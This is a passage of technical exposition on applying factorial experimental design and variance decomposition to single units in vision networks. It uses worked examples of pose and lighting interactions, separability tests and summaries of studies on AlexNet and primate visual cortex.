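Factorial designs also show whether a factor's effect holds under other conditions, an advantage that Yates considered even more important than precision and that still applies here. If one researcher spends three years testing fertilizers on a single variety of a crop, and another then reports that a different variety is much better, the first can only hope that the new variety responds to fertilizer in the same way. Testing the fertilizers on several varieties from the start would have shown whether the response depends on the variety. A lighting sweep on one chair has the same weakness if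 the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about chairs in general.

Claims that go beyond the tested scenes are again subject to something like noise, because the effect of lighting will differ from chair to chair and from background to background, and the experimenter can test only some of them. How this variation affects the designs depends on how the experimenter uses the objects.

If every image shows a different randomly chosen object, differences between objects act like differences in soil, and the comparison of eight runs with 16 applies again. It is usually better to show each object in all the scenes. An object that excites the unit under every light then does no harm, because its overall level cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one response from another. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences in the effect itself. If the effect has standard deviation s across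 K randomly chosen objects, the standard error of its average is:

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

This formula does not include the number of images, so 8,000 images of one chair count as a sample of one object. Averaging over more poses and backgrounds may reduce s, but not if an object's peculiarities are the same in every setting.

Statisticians call the mistake of counting them as 8,000 independent observations pseudo-replication. Bailey suspects it occurred in an experiment where students timed two flights for each of 16 helicopter designs. The two times were surprisingly close for most designs, and Bailey wonders whether the students made only one helicopter per design and flew it twice.

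### How common interactions are

Experimenters often assume that most interactions are small, especially those among three or more factors. Li, Sudarsanam and Frey (2006) checked this in *Regularities in Data from Factorial Experiments*, a meta-analysis of 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. About 41% of main effects were active, meaning large enough to stand out in the data, compared with about 11% of two-factor interactions and 7% of three-factor interactions. Two-factor interactions were also more likely to be active when both factors had active main effects.

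Even at these rates, many interactions can be active because there are so many possible combinations of factors. Nine factors, as in the *MAPS* dataset, form 36 pairs and 84 triples. If the percentages carried over, we would expect about four active main effects, four active two-factor interactions and six active three-factor interactions.

These regularities may not carry over to vision units. The experiments behind them came mainly from engineering, where factors often have fairly steady effects over the ranges that engineers try. Many vision units, however, stay silent until several conditions hold at once. The unit that needs a side view, light from the left and a dark background has seven equally large effects, so its three-factor interaction is as large as any main effect. A unit can behave like this just by adding three contributions and passing the total through a rectifier with a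 high threshold. The matching unit breaks the other regularity, because it has a large interaction between two factors that have no main effects.

Starting near a peak makes the problem worse. At a smooth peak, a small step in any one factor hardly changes the response, so main effects are small and interactions can easily be as large. Experimenters who first find a strong response, as Hubel and Wiesel did, are therefore working where the engineering regularities are least reliable.

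The percentages from engineering may hold better for a unit that stays well above its threshold in all the scenes tested, because the rectifier then changes nothing. But interactions in a network are easy to measure, so there is little reason to rely on those percentages.

### Deciding whether an interaction matters

In a field trial, an apparent interaction may be due to chance. Yates found that the interaction of −14.1 in the peas was not statistically significant, and recommended using the average effects of the two fertilizers. If the four yields were instead a unit's responses to four images, the interaction would certainly be real. Almost every unit will have some interaction between almost any two factors, however small, so testing whether it is exactly zero is pointless.

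Statisticians have methods for experiments without repeats, and Fisher (1937) gave the subject its own section in *The Design of Experiments*. Yates analysed a sugar beet trial with three fertilizers, each at three levels, and only one plot for each of the 27 combinations. Experience suggested that most of the interactions would be small, so Yates used 15 independent comparisons among them to estimate the noise. In a vision unit, small interactions are exact properties of the unit rather than noise, so the same calculation would show how much a simpler description leaves out.

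The experimenter can instead ask how large the interaction is. With two levels per factor, a factor's effect is D + I or D − I, depending on the level of the other factor, where D is the main effect and I is the interaction. If I is a tenth of D, the effect varies by 10% either way, and the main effect describes the unit well. In the peas, I is 42% of D. When I equals D, as in the chair unit, the effect vanishes at one level of the other factor, and when I is larger than D, it reverses there. The ratio of I to D can be misleading if both are tiny, so it helps to compare the interaction with the unit's usual range of responses too. An interaction of 0.01 hardly matters in a unit whose responses run from 0 to 8.

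A large interaction may still be specific to the objects tested. To check this by resampling, the experimenter calculates the interaction for each object, randomly draws the same number of objects with replacement, and averages their interactions. The middle 95% of the averages from a few thousand such draws gives a rough interval for the average interaction across similar objects. The experimenter must draw whole objects rather than individual images, because images of the same object are not independent.

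Suppose one unit has an interaction of 3 to 5 for each of ten objects, averaging 4, and another has an interaction of 40 for one object and 0 for the other nine, which also averages 4. If we resample the ten objects with replacement, the first unit's average always lies between 3 and 5. The second unit's average is 0 in about 35% of resamples, because they miss the unusual object. The interaction is real in both units, but we would expect to find it with a new object only in the first.

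Testing on held-out objects is a stricter check, particularly if the experimenter has searched thousands of units for the largest interactions. Such a search favours units whose interactions happen to be large for the objects used, and resampling the same objects does not correct for this. With 40 objects, for example, the experimenter could use 30 to choose the units and estimate their average interactions, then test whether including the interactions improves predictions of how responses to the other ten change with pose and lighting. If it does, the interactions are not specific to the first 30 objects.

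This approach fits Yates's advice in *A Fresh Look at the Basic Principles of the Design and Analysis*, which came thirty years after the pea trial. Yates thought Fisher had put too much emphasis on significance tests, since experimenters often already know that a treatment has some effect and need to know how large it is. When an effect varied across a random sample of places, Yates used that variation to put limits on the average effect and considered it pointless to test whether the average was zero. Yates also warned that some effects vary more from place to place than others. Effects may likewise differ in how much they vary from object to object, so each main effect and interaction needs its own interval.

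Averaging can also cancel interactions of opposite sign. If a unit's interaction between pose and lighting is 8 for half of the objects and −8 for the other half, the average is 0 and its interval will usually include 0, even though pose and lighting interact strongly for every object. The experimenter should also plot the interaction for each object, which would show that how pose and lighting combine in this unit depends on the object.

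## How interaction depends on the response scale and the choice of factors

Some interactions disappear when the experimenter takes logarithms of the responses, and others when the experimenter measures the light's angle relative to the object instead of the room.

### Sums, products and moving peaks

A response to two factors is additive if it is a sum of one function of each factor, and separable if it is a product. In a third kind of response, the preferred level of one factor moves with the other:

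$$\text{additive: } g(a) + h(b) \qquad \text{separable: } g(a)\,h(b) \qquad \text{moving peak: } T\big(a - p(b)\big)$$

T is a tuning curve with a single peak, and p(b) is the level of a that the unit prefers when the second factor is at level b. A response is inseparable if no product of two functions reproduces it. Here are three invented units, one of each kind:

| Unit and pose | Light from left | Light from front | Light from right |
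|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, front view | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Additive, side view | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Separable, front view | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Separable, side view | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Moving peak, front view | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Moving peak, side view | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Turning the object adds 2 to every response of the additive unit, doubles every response of the separable unit, and moves the third unit's preferred light from the front to the right. A lighting sweep on the front view produces responses of 1, 4, and 2 in all three units, so it cannot distinguish them.

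For the additive and separable units, that sweep still gives the right preference. A separable unit's conditional curve is g(a) times the constant h(b₀), and its marginal curve is g(a) times the average of h, so the two curves have the same shape and differ only in height. If h is zero at the baseline, however, the conditional curve is flat. The chair unit, which gives 8 for a side view lit from the left and 0 otherwise, is separable, but three of its four baselines give at least one misleading flat curve because g or h is zero there. Before a rectifier, h can also be negative, and the sweep then shows the reverse preference.

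### What a change of scale can remove

On the raw scale, the separable unit has an interaction. Moving the light from the left to the front adds 3 to its response in the front view and 6 in the side view. In base-2 logarithms, its responses are 0, 2, 1 in the front view and 1, 3, 2 in the side view. The two views now differ by 1 at every light position, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the response makes the effects add.

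No increasing transformation can make the responses of the unit with the moving peak additive. The unit responds more to light from the front than from the right in the front view, but less in the side view. Increasing transformations preserve the order of the responses, so this reversal remains, and an additive table can't contain one because the same change of light has the same effect in every view.

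Removable interactions are common in other fields. A genetic variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimetres to men than to women, because men are taller on average, so it appears to interact with sex. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) found a highly significant interaction between sex and a genetic score for height (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹) that was no longer significant when they took logarithms of height (p = 0.09). Across 32 traits, they found 188 significant interactions between genetic scores and sex. Taking logarithms eliminated 23.4% of these, and 46.3% lost significance under at least one of the power transformations they tried.

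Logarithms require positive responses, but a unit's response is often exactly zero after a rectifier. Adding a small constant before taking logarithms makes the calculation possible but leaves an interaction. For example, changing the light changes the chair unit's response in the side view but not in the front view. Any strictly increasing transformation keeps equal responses equal and unequal ones unequal, so it cannot remove this interaction, even though the unit is separable and never reverses its preference.

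Larger tables can also contain interactions that no transformation removes, again without a reversal. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the general rule that a transformation can remove any interaction whose lines do not cross on a graph. This table is a counterexample:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
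| Row 3 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The responses increase along every row and down every column, but no order-preserving transformation can make them additive. Suppose one turned each response into a row part r plus a column part c. Since 3 is larger than 2, r₁ + c₂ would exceed r₂ + c₁, and since 8 is larger than 7, r₂ + c₃ would exceed r₃ + c₂. Adding the two inequalities gives r₁ + c₃ > r₃ + c₁, but the responses in those cells are 4 and 6, so the transformation would have reversed their order.

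Even when a transformation removes an interaction, the raw scale may be more useful. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a study of lung cancer in which smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. Adding the separate increases in risk predicts 30.9 for both together, and multiplying the separate risks predicts 221.3. The data were compatible with adding but not with multiplying. The additive scale also suited the researchers' question, which was whether workers exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking, because the answer depends on how many extra cases smoking causes among them.

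The raw scale shows what a vision unit passes to the rest of the network, since the next layer multiplies raw responses by weights and adds them. A log scale is more useful for testing whether the unit keeps the same relative preferences as its overall response rises and falls.

### Interactions made by a threshold

A rectifier can create an interaction in a unit whose input is perfectly additive. With ReLU, the usual rectifier, the response is:

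$$r = \max\big(0,\ g(a) + h(b)\big)$$

The chair unit could arise like this:

| | Before, light from left | Before, light from right | After, light from left | After, light from right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Front view | 0 | −8 | 0 | 0 |

Before the rectifier, turning the chair to the side raises the value by 8 under either light, so the interaction is 0. After the rectifier, the same turn raises the response by 8 with light from the left but has no effect with light from the right. The interaction, which is half the difference between these two effects, is then 4. The sweeps' prediction of −8 for the front view lit from the right matches the value before the rectifier but not the unit's output.

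Recording a unit's value both before and after the rectifier shows where an interaction comes from. In a convolutional or fully connected layer, the value before the rectifier is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant. An interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting responses, so the interaction before the rectifier is the same weighted sum of the interactions in those outputs. Any interaction at that point therefore comes from the previous layer, and any change after the rectifier is due to the unit's own threshold. The value before the rectifier also shows how the factors act when the unit's output is zero, as it usually is for the curve detector 3b:379.

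If only the unit's output is available, the sign of the interaction can help show whether ReLU created it. Sadowski, Dahl and colleagues (2026) prove in *The geometry of G × E* that an increasing transformation that curves upwards turns additive effects into an interaction whose sign is the product of the signs of the two effects. They study genetics, but similar reasoning applies to ReLU because it also bends upwards. If both changes raise the input, ReLU can create only a positive interaction or none, so a negative interaction must already be present in some form in the unit's input.

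ReLU also cannot reverse a preference, because it never decreases. The matching unit, which responds only when the light comes from the side the object faces, therefore cannot be a single threshold applied to an additive input. Two thresholds are enough, because one earlier unit can respond to an object facing left and lit from the left, another can respond to an object facing right and lit from the right, and a later unit can add their responses. Many vision transformers use a smoother function called GELU, which falls slightly below zero before it rises, so a single GELU can reverse small effects.

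### The singular value test

With more than two levels per factor, it is hard to judge by eye how close a table is to a product. Consider a unit that responds most when the light comes from the direction the object faces. The experimenter measures both angles in the room:

| | Light at 0° | Light at 120° | Light at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object faces 0° | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Object faces 120° | 1 | 4 | 1 |
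| Object faces 240° | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Singular value decomposition writes a table M as a sum of separable tables. The first is the separable table closest to M, the second is the closest to what remains, and so on:

$$M = s_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + s_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + s_3 u_3 v_3^{\top} \qquad\qquad \text{share} = \frac{s_1^2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2}$$

Each u is a profile over the poses and each v is a profile over the lights, each scaled so that its squared values add up to 1. The singular values s₁, s₂ and s₃ give the components' sizes, and their squares add up to the sum of the squared responses. The share is 100% if the table is separable, and at least 33% for any table with three rows and three columns.

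In this table, the first profiles are equal at all three levels and s₁ is 6, so the first component is 2 in every cell. The remainder is 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The squared responses add up to 54, of which the first component accounts for 9 × 4 = 36, or 67%, and the remainder for 18. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* uses the first component's share along with a check that needs no special software, in which each row total is multiplied by each column total and divided by the grand total. This would leave a separable table unchanged, but here it gives 6 × 6/18 = 2 in every cell, the same as the first component.

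The first component has a share of 67% only because the average response is large. It describes a unit that responds equally to every combination of pose and light, so its share is poor evidence that the effects of pose and light are separable. Adding 100 to every response would raise the share to 99.98% without changing the interaction. It therefore helps to measure responses from a meaningful zero, such as the response to a blank image.

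A product of row and column terms can capture a high share of the summed squared responses even when the factors add. The best-fitting product captures 99.6% for the additive table with rows 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 4; and 3, 4, 5. The experimenter should fit both a sum and a product and compare their errors.

### Shape and position in AlexNet

In *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018) crossed shape with position for units in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They used 362 white shapes that physiologists had shown to V4 neurons, and moved them sideways in steps of 2 pixels. They rejected a singular value index because in their simulations it was biased upwards for units with small receptive fields or narrow shape preferences. The chair unit is an extreme case, scoring 100% because a table with one nonzero cell is always a product.

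Their own index compares the responses at each pair of positions:

$$TI = \frac{\sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{Cov}(p_i, p_j)}{\sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{SD}(p_i)\,\mathrm{SD}(p_j)}$$

Here pᵢ is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i. The index is 1 if the response is a position profile times a shape preference. It is also 1 for an additive response, because covariance ignores each position's average. The index therefore measures whether the pattern of shape preferences stays the same across positions, not whether the factors multiply. If we replace positions with lights and shapes with poses, the unit in the nine-cell table scores −0.5, which reflects its changing preferences much better than 67% does.

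The index rose with depth, and only the last four of AlexNet's eight main layers had medians close to or above that of 39 V4 neurons. In an untrained copy of the network, units in the fully connected layers at the end very rarely reached the trained medians, so training is largely responsible for preferences that hold across positions. These scores were measured before the rectifier. Scores from later steps within each layer tended to be lower, as expected if thresholds create interactions, although pooling and normalization may also have contributed.

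A sweep of shapes at one position can miss how a unit's preferences change with position. Conv2-113, a unit in the second layer, responded best to shapes with a sharp point at the upper left when the shapes were centred. When they were 13 pixels further left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but its responses to the individual shapes were almost uncorrelated with those at the centre. The photographs that excited it most contained lines at a particular orientation, including lines that were not the edge of anything, whereas sweeping all 362 shapes only at the centre would suggest that the unit detects points at the upper left of objects.

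### Products and sums in the brain

Ratan Murty and Arun (2018), in *Multiplicative mixing of object identity and image attributes*, tested whether neurons in inferotemporal cortex combine the two by adding or multiplying. In their first experiment, they showed monkeys ten objects in nine versions each, which differed in size, position, rotation in the picture plane or viewpoint. They fitted an additive model and a multiplicative model to the responses from half of the trials and used each to predict the other half.

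The product fit slightly better than the sum. With both models built from row and column averages, and each correlation divided by the neuron's reliability, the correlations averaged 1.10 for the product and 1.08 for the sum. Over four experiments, the two models' errors differed significantly in only 46 of 307 neurons, 38 of which favoured the product. Sums and products are hard to tell apart when the numbers vary little. For random numbers averaging 10, the researchers found a correlation of 0.98 between the two. But small differences can add up across neurons. In populations simulated from the fitted models, a classifier identified the object 96% of the time if the neurons multiplied and 87% if they added.

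For objects made of two parts, the sum of a neuron's responses to the parts fitted its response to the whole object better than their product did. This agrees with *Responses to Compound Objects in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex* (Sripati and Olson, 2010). Face cells may be an exception, since an earlier study found that they multiply their responses to facial features.

In a deep network trained to classify objects, the sum also fitted unit responses better than the product did, and both models fitted better in later layers. For these units, Ratan Murty and Arun left out one response at a time and predicted it by multiplying row and column averages. That method is unreliable if responses can be negative, because two negative averages give a positive prediction. Unlike the share above, their separability index divides s₁ by the sum of the singular values without squaring them. This gives 50%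 instead of 67% for the nine-cell table, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

In *Stable readout of observed actions from format-dependent activity*, Lanzilotto, Maranesi and colleagues (2020) applied the same test to the anterior intraparietal area, a part of parietal cortex that responds to the sight of hands manipulating objects. Monkeys watched videos of seven actions, such as grasping and rolling, each in four formats (two viewpoints by two actor postures). The median correlation with held-out trials was 0.38 for the multiplicative model and 0.20 for the additive one. (These values are labelled correlation coefficients in the text but R² in a figure legend.) Two halves of the data correlated at 0.33, less than the multiplicative model's 0.38, probably because fitting a model averages out some of the noise.

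The product's advantage is much clearer here than in inferotemporal cortex, but this does not mean that one format is enough to learn a neuron's preference. Of the 113 units that distinguished between actions, only 50 did so in more than one format. A unit that distinguishes between actions in one format and does not respond in the others fits a product perfectly, as the chair unit does. A classifier trained on the responses to one format did poorly when tested on another.

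### Light direction relative to what?

The unit in the nine-cell table reverses its preferences, so no change of response scale can make its responses additive. A change of coordinates can. If we measure the light's angle from the direction the object faces, the same nine responses form this table:

| | Light at 0° from object | Light at 120° from object | Light at 240° from object |
|---|---|---|---|
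| Object faces 0° | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Object faces 120° | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Object faces 240° | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The interaction between pose and lighting is gone, and the first component's share has risen from 67% to 100%. The result of a pose sweep changes too. If the lamp stays fixed in the room, the unit's response changes as the object turns, but if the lamp turns with the object, the response stays the same. Both sweeps are accurate, but only the first changes the angle between the object and the lamp.

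The rearrangement needs no new images here because the angles are evenly spaced around a full circle. If the lamp can move through only part of a circle, the rearranged table will have gaps, and the experimenter will have to render more scenes.

The camera adds another choice. Turning an object and moving the camera around it can show the same side of the object, but with the lights fixed in the room they produce different shading:

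| Change | Side of object in view | Light relative to object | Light relative to camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the object | Changes | Changes | Stays |
| Move the camera around it | Changes | Stays | Changes |
| Move the light | Stays | Changes | Changes |

Suppose a unit prefers surfaces lit from the left of the picture. Moving the camera can change which side of the picture the light comes from, but turning the object cannot. The two "pose" sweeps could therefore give different curves for the same unit, so an experimenter has to report which one they used. Moving the camera also changes the background unless the background moves with it.

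Comparing poses across objects requires choosing a zero for each one, because 0° for a chair doesn't inherently correspond to 0° for a car. Ratan Murty and Arun aligned their objects at the view that hid most of their features. Responses were separable for these aligned objects, but not when the set included objects with two such views. Misalignment alone can make responses non-separable. If every object has the same viewpoint curve but a different zero, the curve's peak moves from object to object.

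The same reasoning may explain Conv2-113. If the unit prefers a line at a fixed place in the image, its preference is simple in image coordinates, but moving a shape brings a different part of its outline to that place, so the preferred shape changes with position. More generally, Berrington de González and Cox point out that two factors interact near a peak unless the peak's long and short axes line up with them, which there is usually no reason to expect.

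Mirror images suggest another way to recode the factors. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues rendered objects from nine views between −90° and 90°. In AlexNet's fully connected layers, left and right views that mirrored each other produced similar activity for faces, chairs and several other kinds of symmetric object. They compared whole layers and did not vary the lighting, but their result suggests looking for the same symmetry in single units.

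Suppose a unit responds identically to every picture and its mirror image, and an experiment varies which way a symmetric object faces and which side the light comes from. Mirroring the scene where the object faces left and is lit from the left gives the scene where it faces right and is lit from the right, so the unit responds equally to both. It also responds equally to the two scenes where the object faces away from the light. The main effect of left versus right light is therefore zero, and any effect of the light's side appears only as an interaction with pose. If the experimenter instead records whether the light comes from the side the object faces, the whole interaction becomes a main effect.

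## Dividing a unit's response variance among scene factors

Main effects and interactions are in the same units as the response, which makes them hard to compare between a unit whose responses reach 8 and one whose responses reach 800. With ten levels per factor, there are also too many to read. Researchers often summarize them as shares of variance. Some percentage of the variation in a unit's response over a set of scenes comes from pose, some from lighting, and some from their interaction.

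### Splitting the response into terms

The calculation starts with f₀, the average response over all the scenes, and adds a term for each factor's main effect, each pair's interaction, and so on up to the interaction of all n factors:

$$f(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \cdots + f_{12 \ldots n}(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$$

$$f_i(x_i) = \mathrm{E}(f \mid x_i) - f_0 \qquad\quad f_{ij}(x_i, x_j) = \mathrm{E}(f \mid x_i, x_j) - f_i(x_i) - f_j(x_j) - f_0$$

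E(f | xᵢ) is the average response over all scenes in which factor i has level xᵢ. For the chair unit, which gives 8 for a side view lit from the left and 0 otherwise, the average is 2 and every other term is 2 or −2:

| Scene | Response | Average | Pose | Light | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side view, light from left | 8 | 2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Side view, light from right | 0 | 2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
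| Front view, light from left | 0 | 2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| Front view, light from right | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |

The variance of the response is its average squared distance from its mean of 2, which is (36 + 4 + 4 + 4)/4 = 12. The pose, light and interaction terms each have a variance of 4, and these add up to 12.

The variances of the terms always add up to the unit's total response variance if the factors vary independently. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the average product of each pair of terms, so we need those average products to be zero. In any two different terms, at least one contains a factor that the other lacks. If we average the product over that factor while holding the others fixed, the term without the factor stays constant and the term with it averages zero, so the product averages zero. In the table, the products of the pose and interaction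 terms are 4, −4, 4 and −4, which average zero.

Scene factors must vary independently so that averaging over one does not change the mix of the others. Suppose a unit adds 1 for a side view and subtracts 1 for a front view, and also adds 1 for light from the left and subtracts 1 for light from the right. If pose and light are independent, each contributes a variance of 1, for a total of 2. If every side view is lit from the left and every front view from the right, the response is always 2 or −2 and the variance is 4. Half of that variance comes from the correlation between pose and light and cannot be uniquely assigned to either. This problem arises in photographs, but a renderer avoids it by varying the factors independently.

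### First-order and total shares

Dividing each variance by the total gives the shares, which statisticians call Sobol indices. A factor's first-order share counts only its own term. Its total share also counts every interaction that involves it. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, write them like this, with x₋ᵢ here standing for all the factors except i:

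$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}(f \mid x_i)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} \qquad\qquad T_i = \frac{\mathrm{E}\big(\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{-i})\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

A factor's first-order share is the fraction of the response variance that its marginal tuning curve alone accounts for. Its total share is the fraction that would remain unpredictable, on average, if every other factor were known. The numerator of the total share is the variance along a sweep of that one factor, averaged over all possible baselines, so an experimenter can estimate it by repeating the sweep from different baselines, without rendering every combination.

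For the chair unit, pose, light and their interaction each have a share of 4/12, or one third. Pose and light each have a total share of two thirds. These total shares add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. The sweeps over pose confirm the total share for pose. With light from the left, the two poses give responses of 8 and 0, a variance of 16. With light from the right, both give 0, so the variance is 0. The average of the two variances is 8, which is two thirds of the total variance of 12.

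The gap between the two kinds of share can be much wider. Here are the shares of each factor in several invented units, with all levels equally common:

| Unit | First-order share | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| Adds equal effects of pose and light | 50% | 50% |
| Needs a side view and light from the left | 33% | 67% |
| Needs those two and a dark background | 14% | 57% |
| Responds when the light comes from the side the object faces | 0% | 100% |
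| Responds to one combination of five factors with ten levels each | 0.009% | 90% |

In the last row, the five first-order shares together account for less than 0.05% of the variance, while the interaction of all five factors accounts for 59%. Each factor can switch the unit off, but someone who looked only at first-order shares would conclude that none of them matters.

Puy and colleagues describe analysts using first-order shares to rank a model's inputs, and total shares to find inputs they can safely leave out. For a vision unit, a total share of zero means that the factor makes no difference in any of the scenes sampled, while a first-order share of zero means only that the factor's effects cancel on average. When a factor's two shares are equal, it takes part in no interactions, so a single sweep is enough.

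A unit that responds most to light from the left and one that responds most to light from the right can have identical variance shares, so tuning curves are still needed to show what each unit responds to most.

### The sampled scenes set the shares

A share describes a unit together with a particular collection of scenes. Suppose we leave the chair unit alone and change only how often the light comes from the left, keeping side and front views equally common:

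| Images lit from the left | Pose | Light | Interaction | Total share of pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 47% | 47% | 53% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% | 91% |

If a fraction p of the images has light from the left, the first-order share of pose is p/(2 − p). When p is 10%, most images have light from the right, where pose has no effect, so turning the chair does little on average. When p is 90%, pose matters in nearly every image. The ranking of the two factors therefore reverses between 10% and 90%, although the unit is the same. When p is 100%, the set of images is a pose sweep with light from the left as its baseline, and pose accounts for all the variance.

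Sampling can turn an interaction into a main effect. For the unit that responds when the light comes from the side the object faces, pose has a first-order share of 0% when both lights are equally common. If only 10% of images are lit from the left, the unit responds to 90% of objects facing right and 10% of those facing left, and the first-order share of pose rises to 64%.

The range of levels matters in the same way. If a unit's response rises linearly with the height of the lamp, halving the range of heights cuts that factor's variance to a quarter, and the shares of all the other factors go up. So a statement like "lighting explains 20% of this unit's variance" means little unless the experimenter says how far the lamp moved and how often it was in each place. Uniform sampling over a stated range is easy to reproduce. Sampling levels as often as they occur in real photographs would instead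 measure what drives the unit in everyday use, and could make a factor look unimportant just because it seldom changes.

Each factor's share of the variance also depends on the response scale. If pose and light add before the chair unit's rectifier, each accounts for half the variance in the rectifier's input, instead of a third of the variance in its output.

### Rendered chairs and cars in three early networks

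Aubry and Russell applied this decomposition to whole layers of convolutional networks in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*. They tested a network from Oxford's VGG group, AlexNet, and Places, which has the same architecture as AlexNet but was trained to classify scenes instead of objects. In each network they recorded responses from pool5, which is the last layer to keep a spatial layout, and from the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7.

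Their stimuli were 3D models of 1,261 chairs, 701 sofas, 485 cars, 258 beds and 191 toilets. Within a category, the choice of model was one factor, which they called style. They crossed style with one other factor at a time, such as 36 directions the object could face, 36 positions in the image, 40 sizes, 36 lamp positions or 125 colours. For each level of a factor, they averaged the layer's activity over all levels of the other factor and called the result a marginal feature. Across levels, the marginal features give each unit's marginal tuning curve. Subtracting both marginal features from the centred activity left a residual.

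With two fully crossed factors and no noise, the residual is exactly the interaction between them.

These are the shares of variance, averaged over the five categories. "Viewpoint" is itself an average of three separate experiments, on rotation, position and size:

| Network | Component | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| AlexNet | Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
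| AlexNet | Residual | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |
| Places | Viewpoint | 26.8% | 21.4% | 17.8% |
| Places | Style | 26.8% | 39.1% | 49.4% |
| Places | Residual | 46.8% | 39.5% | 32.9% |
| VGG | Viewpoint | 21.2% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| VGG | Style | 26.4% | 44.3% | 56.2% |
| VGG | Residual | 52.4% | 39.3% | 31.5% |

In all three networks, the viewpoint share falls with depth and the style share rises. Aubry and Russell interpret this as growing invariance to viewpoint, and a test on photographs supports this interpretation. They matched 1,000 photographs of chairs to rendered views by how similar AlexNet's activity was for the two images. The best match faced within 20° of the right direction for 60% of the photographs with pool5, compared with 26% with fc7.

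The total shares give less support to the idea of invariance. Adding the residual to the viewpoint share gives 71% in AlexNet's pool5 and 51% in fc7, so about half of fc7's variance is still unpredictable if we know which chair is in the picture but not how it is placed. Much of fc7's dependence on viewpoint differs from chair to chair, and averaging over chairs removes that part. Varying the viewpoint of a single chair would therefore produce a good deal of change in fc7 that does not carry over to other chairs.

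The networks differed more clearly in the colour experiments. In fc7, background colour accounted for 35.1% of the variance in Places but only 14.4% in AlexNet and 14.3% in VGG. Object colour accounted for 34.9%, 24.0% and 25.0%, respectively. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour is a better clue to the type of scene than to the type of object, and that an object's colour is more useful to an object classifier than the background's.

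However, whether AlexNet is more sensitive to object or background colour depends on the stimulus. When the network was shown a plain square on a plain background, with the two colours crossed, background colour accounted for 39.9% of the variance in fc7 and the square's colour for 19.2%. This experiment had no style factor, and the background covered a different part of the image. Both results are valid, but the greater sensitivity to object colour holds only for the rendered objects.

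A third set of flat stimuli showed small black rectangles on white in every combination of 36 positions and 12 aspect ratios. From pool5 to fc7 in AlexNet, the share of response variance due to position fell from 49.8% to 33.9%, the share due to aspect ratio rose from 9.5% to 37.0%, and the share due to their interaction fell from 40.8% to 29.1%.

Real photographs gave the same trends, but weaker. For ten objects in each of eight categories, with 41 views per object, rotation's share of the variance fell only from 35.4% to 29.5% between pool5 and fc7, and the residual's from 43.0% to 40.0%. Ten objects per category are too few to average out the interaction completely. If they are a random sample of their category, about a tenth of the true interaction variance ends up in the rotation term, which would inflate rotation's share by four or five percentage points. With hundreds of 3D models,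 this effect is negligible.

Aubry and Russell state that their shares do not depend on the relative sampling of the factors. They mean the number of samples, so their statement is consistent with the chair unit example. Rendering 120 directions instead of 36 leaves the shares almost unchanged as long as both sets are spread evenly over the same circle, but rendering mostly front views would change them.

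The study leaves open the question about pose, lighting and background. Each experiment with 3D models paired style with only one other factor, so none crossed pose, lighting or background with one another. All the experiments except the one on rotation used a frontal view, so they would miss an effect of lighting that appears only from the side. Aubry and Russell note that their method would allow orientation as an additional factor. The tables in the main paper give no shares of variance for lighting.

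Nor do the shares describe single units. A layer's variance is the sum of the variances of its units, so its share for a factor is an average over units, weighted by how much each one varies:

$$S_{\text{layer}} = \sum_u w_u\, S_u \qquad\qquad w_u = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u)}{\sum_v \mathrm{Var}(f_v)}$$

Suppose half the units in a layer respond only to pose and the other half only to lighting, all with the same variance. Pose and lighting then each account for 50% of the layer's response variance. The shares are the same in a layer where every unit adds equal effects of pose and lighting. To find out whether units specialize, an experimenter has to calculate the shares for each unit separately, which takes no additional images.

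### Repeats on newer networks

No published study appears to have used a renderer to cross pose, lighting and background and then divided the response variance of single units in a current vision model among those factors. Several come close, but each meets only some of these conditions.

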